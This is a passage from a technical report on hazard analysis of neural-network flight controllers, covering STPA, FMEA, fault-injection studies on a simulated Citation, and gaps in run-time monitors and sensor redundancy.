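- H-2: The jet is descending too close to the ground to level off in time. [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: The forces on the jet exceed what its structure or its occupants can bear. [L-1, L-2]

Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the jet must not stall". Prevention can fail, so the team adds a second constraint that requires the crew or the controller to detect a stall and reduce the angle of attack while there is still enough height to recover. The draft design falls short of this second constraint because the policy does not receive the angle of attack, so meeting it depends entirely on the pilot.

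The control structure shows who can command what, and on what information.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Attitude targets; thrust; start recovery; disconnect; all surfaces by hand | Displays, alerts, the view outside, the feel of the motion |
| Mode software | Selects whose commands reach the actuators | Button presses, computer faults |
| Policy | Changes to elevator, ailerons and rudder | Errors in pitch, roll and sideslip; three rates of rotation; current surface commands |

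The team's first description of the controller omitted the mode software, which decides whether the pilot or the policy moves the elevator. They listed it only when they drew the control structure. In a full diagram, commands run downwards from controllers with more authority, and feedback runs upwards. The lines represent information rather than physical wiring, and a line showing a command does not mean the command will be followed. For example, a line from the pilot's disconnect button to the mode software shows that the design provides a way to disconnect, and later steps examine how it could fail.

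### Four ways for one command to be unsafe

Nose-down elevator is the usual first step in recovering from a stall because it reduces the angle of attack, which lets the wing produce its normal lift again. In normal flight, the same command can send the aircraft into the ground, so the description of an unsafe control action always includes its context. For each command, the analyst considers four possibilities: the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or holds it too long.

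Here is one example of each for nose-down elevator. The times and heights are illustrative.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-1: The policy does not command nose-down elevator when recovery mode is on and the wing has stalled. | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The policy commands nose-down elevator when the wing has not stalled and the jet is below 300 m. | H-2 |
| Wrong time | UCA-3: The pilot commands nose-down elevator more than two seconds after recovery mode has switched off in a stall. | H-1, H-2 |
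| Wrong duration | UCA-4: The policy keeps the elevator nose down after the wing has recovered from the stall. | H-2, H-3 |

The nose-down commands from MCAS in the 737 MAX accidents were unsafe control actions much like UCA-2.

UCA-4 is worded as it is because the policy outputs changes of surface angle, so an output of zero leaves the elevator where it is. After a full nose-down command, the policy has to send nose-up changes for about a second to bring the elevator back to neutral. The wording "the policy sends nose-down outputs for too long" would miss the case in which the outputs stop promptly but the elevator stays fully nose-down. It is also unsafe for the policy to bring the elevator back before the angle of attack has fallen far enough, because the wing then stays stalled or soon stalls again.

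### Tracing the commands to their causes

The last step produces loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, and others explain how a good command could fail to take effect, for example because the elevator jams. Leveson and Thomas begin with the controller's internal picture of the aircraft, which they call its process model. A pilot's process model is a mental picture, which can be wrong. The jet's policy has only inputs and weights, with no separate process model to inspect, so the analyst has to ask which states of the aircraft its inputs fail to distinguish.

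UCA-4, the nose-down command that lasts too long, could result from a wrong measurement. For example, the jet stalls with its nose 12 degrees up, the pilot presses the recovery button, and the pitch sensor freezes at 12 degrees. Recovery mode aims for zero pitch, so the policy receives a 12-degree error that never shrinks. It drives the elevator to the nose-down stop in about a second. The wing recovers from the stall, but the nose keeps dropping past the horizon while the measured pitch stays at 12 degrees up. The policy also receives the pitch rate, which shows the nose dropping, but only tests could establish how it responds when the two measurements disagree.

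This scenario leads to a requirement that software outside the policy compare the change in measured pitch with the change implied by the pitch rate. With the wings level and the nose dropping at 10 degrees a second, a frozen pitch sensor would be off by 10 degrees after one second. The check needs its own analysis, because if it cuts off the policy halfway through a recovery, the pilot has to finish the recovery.

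UCA-1, the missing nose-down command, can occur even when every sensor reads correctly. Suppose the jet has stalled with its nose 8 degrees below the horizon and its flight path 26 degrees below. Because recovery mode aims for zero pitch, the policy receives an 8-degree error and commands nose-up elevator, which keeps the wing stalled. The same inputs can occur in an ordinary descent, where nose-up elevator would be correct, so adding stalls to the policy's training cannot by itself make it respond differently in the two situations. The requirements are therefore to supply the policy with angle of attack, to replace the zero-pitch target until the wing recovers, and then to train and test the policy in stalls.

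The command in UCA-3 can come late because the pilot wrongly believes the policy is in control. Suppose the pilot presses the recovery button in a stall and a "RECOVERY" light comes on. While tightening their grip on the controls, the pilot touches the disconnect button. The mode software returns the elevator to the pilot, but the light stays on because the designers wired it to the recovery button rather than to the source of the elevator commands. The pilot waits for the policy to lower the nose, but its commands no longer reach the elevator. If the jet is sinking along the same 26-degree path at 50 m/s, it loses about 22 metres of height a second, or 88 metres in the four seconds the pilot takes to realise this. The light must show whose commands are reaching the elevator, and an alert must sound if recovery mode ends while the jet is still stalled.

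Two controllers can also have conflicting information about the same conditions. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that lands itself under the supervision of a remote operator. The aircraft has no measurement of the crosswind on the ground. Its software infers from sideslip at altitude that the crosswind is too strong, and aborts the landing with too little fuel left. The operator could order the aircraft to land, but has a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable, expects a normal landing and does not send the order in time. Both responses are reasonable given the information available. The design never gave the operator and the software the same information about the wind, so repairing a component would not help.

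### The XQ-58A analysis

Bowers, a flight-test engineer, and Thomas, an MIT researcher who co-wrote the STPA handbook, applied the method to the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, before neural networks flew it. In *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, the Air Force Research Laboratory describes a three-hour flight on 25 July 2023 as the first of its machine-learning algorithms on this aircraft. The algorithms were agents that engineers had trained in simulation with deep reinforcement learning. They commanded normal acceleration (how hard the aircraft pulls, in g), roll rate and throttle, and the aircraft's flight computer turned these commands into movements of the control surfaces. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents.

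The test team already had three sets of safeguards. On the aircraft, limiters clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range, and an automatic cut-off disabled the agent if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits. The engineers had also trained the agent to stay within limits and given it a way to disable itself. Finally, test procedures specified when the remote pilot should disable the agent by hand.

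The STPA work took three sessions. The first, with four days of training and analysis, covered only the aircraft. The second lasted five days, again with training, and added the agent. The third lasted two days and examined the aircraft with more detail about the agent. The control structure included the software, the test conductor, the remote pilot, the operator who loaded the agent's tasks, and the pilot of a chase aircraft. Bowers and Thomas treated the network as a black box that could do anything at any time and examined whether the safeguards could handle it.

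The limiters had two gaps. They checked each command separately, so they could not stop a dangerous combination. For example, a hard pull and idle throttle might each be within limits but together could slow an aircraft into a stall. The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands. If the roll-rate limit were 60 degrees a second, commands of 10, −20, 40 and −60 would all pass, even though the aircraft would rock harder each time. The invented jet's limit on each elevator change has the same weakness, because a growing oscillation can consist entirely of small steps. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that would prevent unsafe manoeuvres.

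The test team could not easily change the automatic cut-off's altitude and airspeed limits, so they could only test the cut-off in flight by approaching the real limits. With adjustable limits, a team could set a minimum altitude high above the ground, descend through it and check that the cut-off worked. Bowers and Thomas recommended limits that testers can change, and asked for testers to join the design work earlier.

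Their third finding is much like the jet's misleading recovery light. The remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions, and the pilot's display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent was not flying. The abstract of the project's 2023 conference paper, which MIT's aeronautics department reprinted in *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, describes the resulting confusion over who was in control as potentially catastrophic. It also reports that a scripted manoeuvre for handing the aircraft back to the pilot introduced further risks. The manoeuvre brought roll and pitch to zero and held the current speed before the handover. The same zero-pitch target would be wrong for the invented jet in a stall.

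The Air Force Research Laboratory says the July flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework", while Bowers and Thomas call the framework effective but imperfect. A single successful flight cannot show which description is right, since nothing in the Laboratory's account suggests that the agent tried the combinations the limiters would have let through. The team did the STPA work after the ordinary airworthiness and safety assessments, so its findings were things those assessments had missed. Part of the gain may have come simply from more people spending up to eleven more days on the aircraft, but it is hard to say how much without another team using a different method for the same time. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to cover some gaps with restrictive test procedures, and Bowers and Thomas advise doing the analysis while engineers can still change the design.

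### The planned Have Leash test

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) began their analysis before the design was fixed. They analysed a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", so their results concern a plan, not observed flight behaviour. In the plan, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would be either an X-62 (a modified F-16) or a Learjet, and would carry a safety pilot who can take control at any time.

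The upper level of the diagram shows the ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft, and the lower level traces 17 signals within the wingman. Inside the wingman, the network sends its commands to a run-time assurance monitor, which changes them if they would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted area. The monitor passes the result to a selector, which sends either that command or the safety pilot's to the airframe. A separate envelope monitor switches the selector to the safety pilot if a quantity such as angle of attack or airspeed passes its limit, or if the pilot asks for control.

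Hobbs and colleagues list six hazards and five accidents to prevent, including the loss of the test's purpose. They give no total for the unsafe control actions, but their appendix contains 69, counting repeated entries once, and 86 numbered requirements. Their definition of an unsafe control action includes faulty feedback as well as commands, which explains much of the total. Of the 69, 42 concern messages from the lead to the wingman. Most of these consider what happens if one item in the lead's position report, such as speed or fuel, is wrong or missing.

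In one of the traced examples, the run-time assurance monitor itself sends a command that leads to a collision or a loss of control, because the wingman has reached an angle of attack outside the range engineers designed the monitor for. If they designed it for angles up to 15 degrees but the envelope monitor allows 20, then between 15 and 20 degrees the run-time assurance monitor would be correcting commands in conditions it was not designed for, and the envelope monitor would not yet have called in the safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require collision avoidance and enforcement of the permitted area to work across the whole range that the envelope monitor allows. A team that checked each monitor only against its own specification could miss this gap, because both monitors might pass.

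In another example, the envelope monitor's status display shows the monitor as disengaged when it has engaged. The safety pilot may then not know that it is time to fly, and the aircraft could start to lose control. The requirement here is weaker. The monitor must report its correct status, and the crew must follow a contingency plan if an error cannot be corrected. This repeats the aim without giving an engineer anything to build. A better version might require a second indication that comes directly from the selector. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements are at an early research stage.

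The exercise still changed the design on paper. It revealed missing feedback signals and led the team to add a check on the boundaries the crew enters. The check is meant to ensure that the wingman starts each test far enough from the edge of its area and from the lead for the monitor to prevent a violation.

Only four of the 69 unsafe control actions concern the network's output. One of them covers every dangerous command the network might give, from those that cause a near collision to those that cause a loss of control. The only cause listed is training that did not account for the safety constraints. The requirement is to train the network with penalties for approaching the limits, with run-time assurance, or with both. This is sensible, and similar to how Demir and colleagues corrected their recovery policy after it exposed the pilot to negative g. But it does not help a tester work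 out where to look for the dangerous commands.

### What each method finds

STPA supplements two older procedures. The functional hazard assessment (FHA) produced the list of the jet's failure conditions and their severity ratings. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with the components, list the ways each can fail, and work out how each failure affects the aircraft.

| Method | Starting point | What it finds for the jet | What it leaves open |
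|---|---|---|---|
| FHA | Each function | A failed recovery is catastrophic near the ground | Which commands cause the failure, and when |
| FMEA | Each component | A frozen pitch sensor can drive the jet into a dive | Wrong commands from healthy components |
| STPA | Each command in its context | The policy withholds nose-down elevator in a stall; the pilot does not know that recovery mode is off | How often any of this happens |

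FMEA is least effective for a learned policy. An engineer can list "wrong output" as a failure mode of the network and work out its effects, but examining components one by one will not show that the output is wrong in stalls and right in descents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which deals with AI systems outside aviation, argues more generally that splitting a complex system into components is a poor way to understand its failures, because some of them come from interactions between components.

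Thomas (2024) argues that FHA, by breaking an aircraft down into functions, does not reveal functions that are missing or unsafe as designed. His example is a list that covers trajectory, energy and the cabin environment but omits giving the crew the indications they need. The jet's FHA has a similar gap, because nobody listed "show who is in control" as a function. FHA can still address losses in which no part fails, since the jet's team rated each failure condition whatever its cause, but the ratings did not show how such a loss could happen.

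The broadest evidence for STPA comes from *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), which the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy. About 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, ICAO, NASA and Brazil's aviation regulator learned the method and tried it on real systems that had already been through standard assessments. The organisers then compared the results with problems that had emerged in service, which they had kept from the participants. The participants found real flaws that earlier teams had overlooked, and most believed STPA would catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice.

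I would not read this as a measurement of how much better STPA is, and neither does the study's own list of limitations.

The findings are the participants' opinions, and the first author co-wrote the STPA handbook. Anyone judging the 737 MAX already knew what had gone wrong. Nobody applied STPA to a full certification project, and the FAA had no guidance for applicants who wanted to submit an STPA analysis.

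Leveson and Thomas go further and argue that tools built on their model of accidents can include everything the older methods find. A frozen sensor can appear in an STPA loss scenario, as it did for the jet, but the analyst finds it only by thinking of it while explaining a particular command. An engineer doing FMEA works through the parts list and so checks every sensor. Certification also needs severity classes and failure rates, which STPA does not supply. The jet's team therefore has good reason to use all three methods and compare the results.

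### The policy as a black box

Users of these methods disagree about how far to look inside the network. Bowers and Thomas assumed that it could do anything at any time, so their analysis does not depend on anyone explaining thousands of weights, and it remains valid if engineers retrain the agent. The assumption also stops a team from dismissing a dangerous command just because the network has never given it in simulation.

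By contrast, *RL-STPA* (2026) holds that analysts must reinterpret the steps of STPA for trained neural policies, because the steps map clearly only onto engineered components. The Have Leash analysis shows why this matters. If the network may do anything, "the network gave a bad command" explains every unsafe control action equally well, and the team stops looking for causes. It then learns nothing about the reward, the inputs or the missing training flights, all of which it could correct.

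The choice depends on whether switching the policy off makes the aircraft safe. On the XQ-58A, the remote pilot could disable a misbehaving agent and fly the aircraft, so the team could concentrate on making the cut-off and the handover work. The same approach suits the jet's attitude hold in cruise, provided the pilot notices the problem in time. It does not suit stall recovery, because disconnecting the policy after a wrong command leaves the pilot in the same stall with less height. If the team assumed the policy could do anything, it would have to accept that the policy might fail on every demand, and could not claim the illustrative one failure in 1,000 that the safety target allows. To support that claim, the team needs evidence about which stalls and other upsets the policy gets wrong.

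## Hazards from hardware faults

So far, most of the invented jet's dangerous commands have come from working equipment. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines what happens when equipment breaks. For a flight controller, it is natural to go through the parts in the order of the control loop: sensors, computer, actuators, airframe. All numbers for the jet are still illustrative.

### Sensors

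A biased sensor is wrong by a constant amount. As with the false bank reading described earlier, the policy holds the aircraft at the wrong attitude while the measured tracking error stays at zero, so that error cannot reveal the fault.

A frozen sensor repeats its last value, so in steady cruise its output looks the same as a healthy sensor's. If the bank reading freezes at zero and the pilot then asks for a 20-degree bank, the policy receives a 20-degree error that never shrinks. At a roll rate of 10 degrees a second, the jet passes the target after two seconds and the 45-degree edge of its design domain after four and a half. Software can detect the fault by adding up the measured roll rate over time and comparing the total with the change in the bank reading. Small errors in the measured rate also accumulate, so the comparison works over seconds but not hours.

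Delayed data are correct but old. If the jet rolls at 30 degrees per second and the data arrive 0.2 seconds late, the measured bank angle is 6 degrees behind the true one. The policy stops the roll too late, then corrects the overshoot too late, and the jet may start to oscillate. The Citation's policy uses only measurements from the current step, so it cannot detect the delay. A time stamp on each measurement lets other software check its age.

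Sensor noise makes the readings jump around the true value. The policy turns some of this noise into control-surface movement, which wears the actuators even if the flight path hardly changes. Averaging several readings reduces the noise but adds delay.

### Computer memory and deadlines

Radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in memory. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) reports experiments with bit flips in a network that steers a drone by camera. Flips in the weights did more harm than flips in the intermediate results, partly because this kind of network reuses each weight across the whole image. Flips in the input did little harm, since each affected a single frame and neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Of three 16-bit number formats, the one with the fewest bits for the whole-number part was the most resilient.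 Flipping the largest of 4 such bits changes the value by 8, while flipping the largest of 10 changes it by 512 and so does far more damage.

Some designers run chips at a lower voltage to save energy and accept the bit errors this causes. *BERRY* (2023) found that such errors reduced the rate of successful drone flights, and proposed a training method that makes the policy more robust to them.

A corrupted input that lasts one step can move the elevator by only 0.2 degrees, even though the jet's nine inputs have far less redundancy than a camera image. A corrupted weight, however, stays wrong and can drive the elevator to its stop in a second.

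The network's design can also spread the error. Each hidden layer in Dally and van Kampen's controller rescales its 64 values to a common mean and variance. If a corrupted weight makes one value enormous, the rescaling shrinks the differences among the other 63 to almost nothing, and the next layer receives hardly any information about the aircraft.

The previous surface command, to which the software adds each new output, is also vulnerable. A bit flip there can change the command by any amount at once, bypassing the 0.2-degree limit. A check after the addition can reject such a jump. To detect bit flips in the weights of a frozen policy, software can regularly compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and compare it with the value recorded at release.

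The policy has 10 milliseconds to complete each step. The network is small, so other software on the same processor is a more likely cause of a missed deadline than the policy itself. When no new command arrives, the surfaces stay where they are. On an unstable airframe with a growth rate of 1 per second, a half-second gap lets a disturbance grow by 65%. Repeated misses also slow the controls. If the policy completes only every other step, the elevator takes two seconds to reach its stop instead of one. A watchdog timer detects missed steps by raising an alarm unless the program resets it in time.

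### Actuators and airframe

The jet's policy, like the Citation's, receives its own current commands but not the measured positions of the surfaces. A jam therefore affects its inputs only indirectly, through errors that do not shrink, and the command keeps moving away from the surface's actual position. If an obstruction stops the elevator at 2.5 degrees nose up while the command climbs to 12 degrees, the policy must output nose-down commands for almost half a second before the elevator starts to move back. If the obstruction clears while the command is still at 12 degrees, the elevator jumps by 9.5 degrees. A slow actuator has much the same effect as delayed data. Software can check for both jams and slow actuators by comparing each command with the measured position of the surface.

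Checking the elevator's movement does not reveal that part of the tail has broken off if the elevator still moves correctly. Structural damage, ice and a shifted centre of gravity change how the aircraft responds to a correct surface movement. To detect them, software has to compare the measured response with the one predicted by a model of the aircraft in normal condition.

Ice also invalidates part of the design domain. If it cuts the wing's maximum lift by 30%, the stalling speed rises by a factor of 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. At 45 degrees of bank, the jet's stalling speed goes from 59 to 71 m/s, so the jet can stall while still above the corrected speed limit of 65 m/s for that bank.

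The table gives a first FMEA for the jet. Its last column refers to the failure conditions rated earlier: loss of attitude control (FC-1), an undetected erroneous command (FC-2) and a failed recovery (FC-3).

| Fault | Effect on the policy or jet | Possible detection | Can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased bank sensor | Holds the wrong bank accurately | Independent measurement of bank | FC-2, FC-3 |
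| Frozen bank sensor | Keeps rolling after a turn command | Comparison with roll rate | FC-2, FC-3 |
| Late or noisy data | Overshoot, oscillation, actuator wear | Time stamps; noise level | FC-2 |
| Corrupted weight | Surface may run to its stop | Checksum; second computer | FC-2, FC-3 |
| Missed deadlines | Surfaces hold still or move slowly | Watchdog | FC-1, FC-3 |
| Jammed or slow surface | Errors persist; command runs ahead | Command against measured position | FC-1, FC-3 |
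| Tail damage | Elevator has less effect | Response against model | FC-1, FC-3 |
| Ice | Earlier stall, more drag | Ice detector; extra thrust needed | FC-2, FC-3 |
| Centre of gravity too far aft | Less stability; trouble pitching down | Unusual elevator position in steady flight | FC-1, FC-3 |

### Six faults on a simulated Citation

Dally and van Kampen tested a SAC controller on faults that were absent from its training. They trained the attitude policy first, then the altitude policy with the attitude policy in place, and froze both. They simulated actuator lag and limits on control-surface travel but assumed ideal sensors.

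Accuracy was measured by the normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the target as a percentage of the target's range, averaged over altitude, roll and sideslip. The healthy aircraft had an error of 2.64% on a flight with climbing turns at 40 degrees of bank, and its altitude stayed within 15 metres of the target. The normalised error ranged from 1.95% to 3.16% at other combinations of speed and altitude, and rose to 5% when the targets changed quickly.

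They published no such percentages for the faults. The evidence is a plot of one flight for each fault, in which the fault starts 10 to 30 seconds into the flight.

| Fault | What changed in the simulation | Response of the frozen policies |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed rudder | Stuck at −15 degrees | Stable climb; roll about 15 degrees and pitch about 5 degrees off target |
| Weak ailerons | 70% less effective | Aileron deflection more than doubled; tracking almost unchanged |
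| Restricted elevator | Travel cut from −20.05 and +14.90 degrees to ±2.5 | Good tracking; highest pitch rate about halved |
| Damaged horizontal tail | 70% less elevator effect and pitch damping | Elevator deflection quadrupled; large pitch and altitude errors |
| Icing | Maximum lift 30% lower; drag coefficient up by 0.06 | Climb completed; altitude error of 20 m; speed 13% lower |
| Shifted centre of gravity | 0.25 m aft | Constant pitch error; large altitude error in descent |

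The aircraft stayed stable in all six cases, even though the policies had only flown a healthy aircraft. But stable flight can still be dangerous. If the invented jet's wing extends 8 metres on each side, a 15-degree roll error puts one tip about 2 metres lower than the wing's centre. On a low-winged jet, that tip may hit the runway on landing. The shifted centre of gravity made it hard for the Citation to pitch down, which would hinder recovery from a stall.

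In the icing case, Dally and van Kampen suggest that the policy limited its nose-up elevator to avoid the stall region. This is doubtful because the policy's inputs include neither airspeed nor angle of attack. The policy may have limited the elevator for another reason, and it cannot be relied on to do so in a different climb.

Retraining the attitude policy on each damaged aircraft left performance the same or worse in five of the six cases. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of training on a damaged aircraft. Training was unreliable even on the healthy aircraft, where only 7 of 27 attempts (26%) produced a pair of policies with an error under 5%. The fault results therefore apply only to the selected policies, and a retrained pair would need to be tested again.

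They also claim a robustness that model-based controllers cannot achieve. They did not fly a model-based controller through their own six cases, and their comparisons with published results for similar aircraft and faults are not enough to support the claim.

Another test added sensor noise and bias at levels measured on the real aircraft, and two upward gusts of 15 feet per second, each lasting three seconds. At an airspeed of 90 m/s, such a gust raises the angle of attack by about 3 degrees. The commands became slightly noisy, but the flight stayed stable and the errors were similar to those with ideal sensors.

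These were normal errors in working sensors. *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning* (Teirlinck and van Kampen, 2024) uses measurements from the same aircraft and lists the bias in pitch and roll as 0.004 radians, or 0.23 degrees. A sensor that freezes or reads 50 degrees wrong is a different problem. Two separate gusts are also much milder than continuous turbulence.

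### Adding learning in flight

Teirlinck and van Kampen combined a frozen SAC policy with an algorithm that learns during the flight. They inserted extra layers into the attitude network that at first pass every signal through unchanged, so the hybrid starts out flying exactly like the SAC policy. The second algorithm, incremental dual heuristic programming, then adjusts only the inserted layers. It relies on a simple local model of the aircraft that it updates at every step:

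Δx(t+1) = F · Δx(t) + G · Δa(t)

Here Δx is the change in the aircraft's state from one step to the next, and Δa is the change in the surface commands. F describes how the motion continues by itself, and G how strongly the surfaces affect it. If the elevator weakens, its entries in G shrink, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to match.

| Case | Error, SAC alone | Error, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy aircraft | 2.77% | 2.03% |
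| Elevator 70% less effective | 7.99% | 2.53% |
| Ailerons 90% less effective | 3.28% | 2.46% |

The healthy flight included steeper turns than the other two, so its errors are not directly comparable with theirs. Only the elevator case showed a clear gain, of 5.46 percentage points. With weak ailerons the gain was 0.82 points, hardly more than the 0.74 on the healthy aircraft, so online learning may have corrected a general inaccuracy and done little to compensate for the fault. The hybrid also oscillated more in pitch, especially with noisy sensors.

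Learning in flight adds hazards that a frozen policy does not have, and the first is that the learning can fail. The hybrid needs an initial minute of training in the air, and the aircraft strayed from its targets during the first 20 seconds. With the normal settings, 36 of 50 training sessions succeeded, while the others became unstable or produced commands that were too jerky. With smaller random starting values, all 50 succeeded. Teirlinck and van Kampen propose that the controller can safely fall back on the SAC policy if a session fails, but they do not report testing a fallback during a fault.

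The algorithm can also learn from a faulty sensor's readings. Rapid oscillations in the measurements made its model inconsistent, so its inputs had to be filtered. A frozen bank-angle sensor could do more damage. Aileron movements would appear to have no effect on the bank angle, so the algorithm might underestimate the ailerons' effectiveness and command larger deflections. The reward would not correct the error, because it is calculated from the same reading.

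The model gives every past measurement equal weight, which is also a problem on long flights. In the tests, the faults came 30 seconds into the flight. After three hours of healthy cruise, the model could hold about a million healthy samples, and data from a fault would then change it only slowly unless the software discounted older data. A checksum also no longer protects the adjustable weights, because they are supposed to change.

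*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes flight tests of a related method on a Citation II as the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning in an automatic flight control system for that category of aircraft. The method in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* is incremental approximate dynamic programming. Like the hybrid, it learns a local model, but it does not use SAC. The flights show that learning in flight is practical on such an aircraft, but they do not validate the hybrid's simulated results.

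### From six survived faults to fault tolerance

Surviving six faults does not show that a policy tolerates faults in general. Even if the six had been drawn at random from all the faults the jet might meet, six successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39%. Dally and van Kampen instead chose the faults, fixed the size of each and introduced them near 2,000 metres and 90 m/s. They tested other speeds and altitudes only with the fault-free aircraft.

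The study tested six faults individually but none of their 15 possible pairs. This gap matters because one fault can weaken the controls needed to correct another. With the rudder jammed, the policy kept control by moving the ailerons and elevator around new positions. If the ailerons had also lost 70% of their effect, the same correction would have needed 3.3 times the aileron deflection, possibly more than the ailerons could give.

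Later studies tested single faults more thoroughly. Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, ran six similar faults 30 times each. They compared a policy trained with TD3, an algorithm related to SAC, with the best of a population of 50 policies that they improved through selection, mutation and reinforcement learning. The evolved policy tracked significantly better in four cases. TD3 did slightly better with the jammed rudder, which caused by far the largest errors.

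In *Towards Intelligent Fault-Tolerant Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, Zongo and Li applied two other training methods to the same list of faults and also found the jammed rudder notably hard. They leave simultaneous faults and flight tests to future work.

The agreement on the rudder is a good reason for the jet's team to put that fault high on its own list. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these simulator studies use the same Citation model from Delft. If that model misrepresents flight at large sideslip angles, repeating the test with another algorithm will not reveal the error.

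### Faults the policy hides

In Teirlinck and van Kampen's test with ailerons at a tenth of their normal effectiveness, the SAC policy kept the tracking error small by raising the largest aileron deflection from about 4 degrees to 26. With the fault, 26 degrees has roughly the effect that 2.6 degrees had before. A pilot watching only the bank angle would notice little, although the policy had used up much of the aircraft's reserve roll control.

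A weak elevator could go unnoticed on the invented jet in the same way. Suppose the elevator loses 70% of its effectiveness in cruise. Corrections that used to take 2 degrees of elevator now take 6.7, but the attitude stays steady and no alarm sounds. If the jet stalls an hour later, recovery would take 33 degrees of nose-down elevator instead of 10, and the elevator stops at 20. The crew discovers the fault when the recovery fails, and what was a minor nuisance in cruise becomes FC-3.

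The policy may not detect that a control surface has reached its limit. When Gavra and van Kampen limited the ailerons to 1 degree, the TD3 policy still commanded nearly 10 degrees because nothing in its inputs indicated the new limit. The evolved policy stayed within the limit, but only because it flew more gently in general, so a more demanding manoeuvre could have made it command too much deflection as well.

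Good tracking can make a fault harder to find because it reduces the visible error, and online learning reduces it further, as it did in the elevator case. The jet needs a separate alert that compares the surface deflection with what the manoeuvre normally requires and warns the crew before the surface reaches its travel limit.

Two studies from 2026 pass fault information directly to the controller. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the policy receives six numbers that encode whether each aileron and the rudder is stuck, and at what angle. The study assumes that this information is available in flight, for example from a module that compares commands with measured surface positions. If the module wrongly reports a stuck rudder, the policy will fly a healthy aircraft as though it were damaged, so the module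 needs its own row in the FMEA.

In *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, Wafi (2026) estimates actuator and sensor faults on a simulated quadcopter and combines the estimates with a learned controller. The estimator compares measurements with a linear model of the quadcopter near hover. Wafi proves that the estimation error shrinks to zero when faults are constant and there are no disturbances, and stays within a bound when faults change slowly and disturbances are limited.

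A frozen bank sensor may not meet those conditions. Its error is the difference between the frozen reading and the true bank angle, so if the aircraft rolls at 30 degrees a second, the error changes at the same rate. A linear model is also least accurate far from the flight condition it describes, which for the jet means during an upset.

### Sensors shared by the policy and its monitor

A run-time assurance monitor, like the one planned for Have Leash, is the usual safeguard against a policy that nobody can fully predict. It fails if it depends on the same faulty measurement as the policy. Suppose the jet's monitor takes over at 60 degrees of bank and the bank sensor reads 25 degrees low. At a true bank of 70 degrees, the policy and the monitor both receive 45, so the monitor doesn't take over. The cockpit display may show 45 as well. On the 737 MAX, one false angle-of-attack reading likewise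 affected several systems at once.

Adding a second sensor helps less than one would expect from multiplying the failure rates. If each sensor has a probability of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour of reading falsely, two independent sensors both do so in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁸. But if 1% of the faults come from a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, a wrong calibration or an error in their shared software, that probability is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher. The two sensors may then agree on the same wrong value, in which case comparing them does not reveal the fault. Adding a third sensor of the same type does not solve this, because a majority vote selects the wrong value when two sensors agree on it, even if the third is correct.

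A check based on different physics is harder to fool. In a steady, level, coordinated turn, the rate at which the heading changes depends on the bank φ and the speed V:

heading rate = g · tan φ / V

At 90 m/s, a jet banked at 50 degrees turns about 7.4 degrees a second. If the bank sensor reads zero while the heading changes that fast, the bank reading is almost certainly wrong. The monitor can make this check with a heading sensor and an airspeed sensor that the policy does not use. But this relationship between bank angle, airspeed and turn rate does not hold in a stall or a spin, so the check is least useful when the pilot has just pressed the recovery button.

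## Erroneous commands in stalls, spins and other upsets

In a stall or spin, the policy can give a dangerous command even when every sensor reads correctly and every actuator works. The jet's safety team needs to know what causes such commands, because the cause determines what testers should look for and what engineers should change. Numbers for the jet remain illustrative.

### States that are rare or absent in training

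A network outputs a command for any nine input values, including combinations that never occurred in training. Training adjusts the weights so that the commands work in the flights stored in the replay buffer. The same weights also determine the commands in other conditions, but they were never adjusted using rewards from those conditions. For example, if the jet's sideslip stayed below 10 degrees throughout training, the output at 30 degrees may continue the trend from smaller angles, level off or reverse. The command itself does not indicate that it is an extrapolation.

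Rare states such as stalls can also be hard to learn because few training batches include them. If one buffer entry in 2,000 comes from a stall, a random batch of 256 entries contains a stall only about one time in eight. Each update improves the average over its batch, so an update without stall data may undo what an earlier one improved. The team can start more training runs in stalls, but this leaves less practice for everything else.

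The rules for ending a training run can also leave gaps in the training. Demir and colleagues stopped every run that went below −2 g. This trained their policy to stay above that limit, but gave it no training in how to recover if, for example, a gust pushed the real aircraft to −2.5 g.

### Wrong critic estimates

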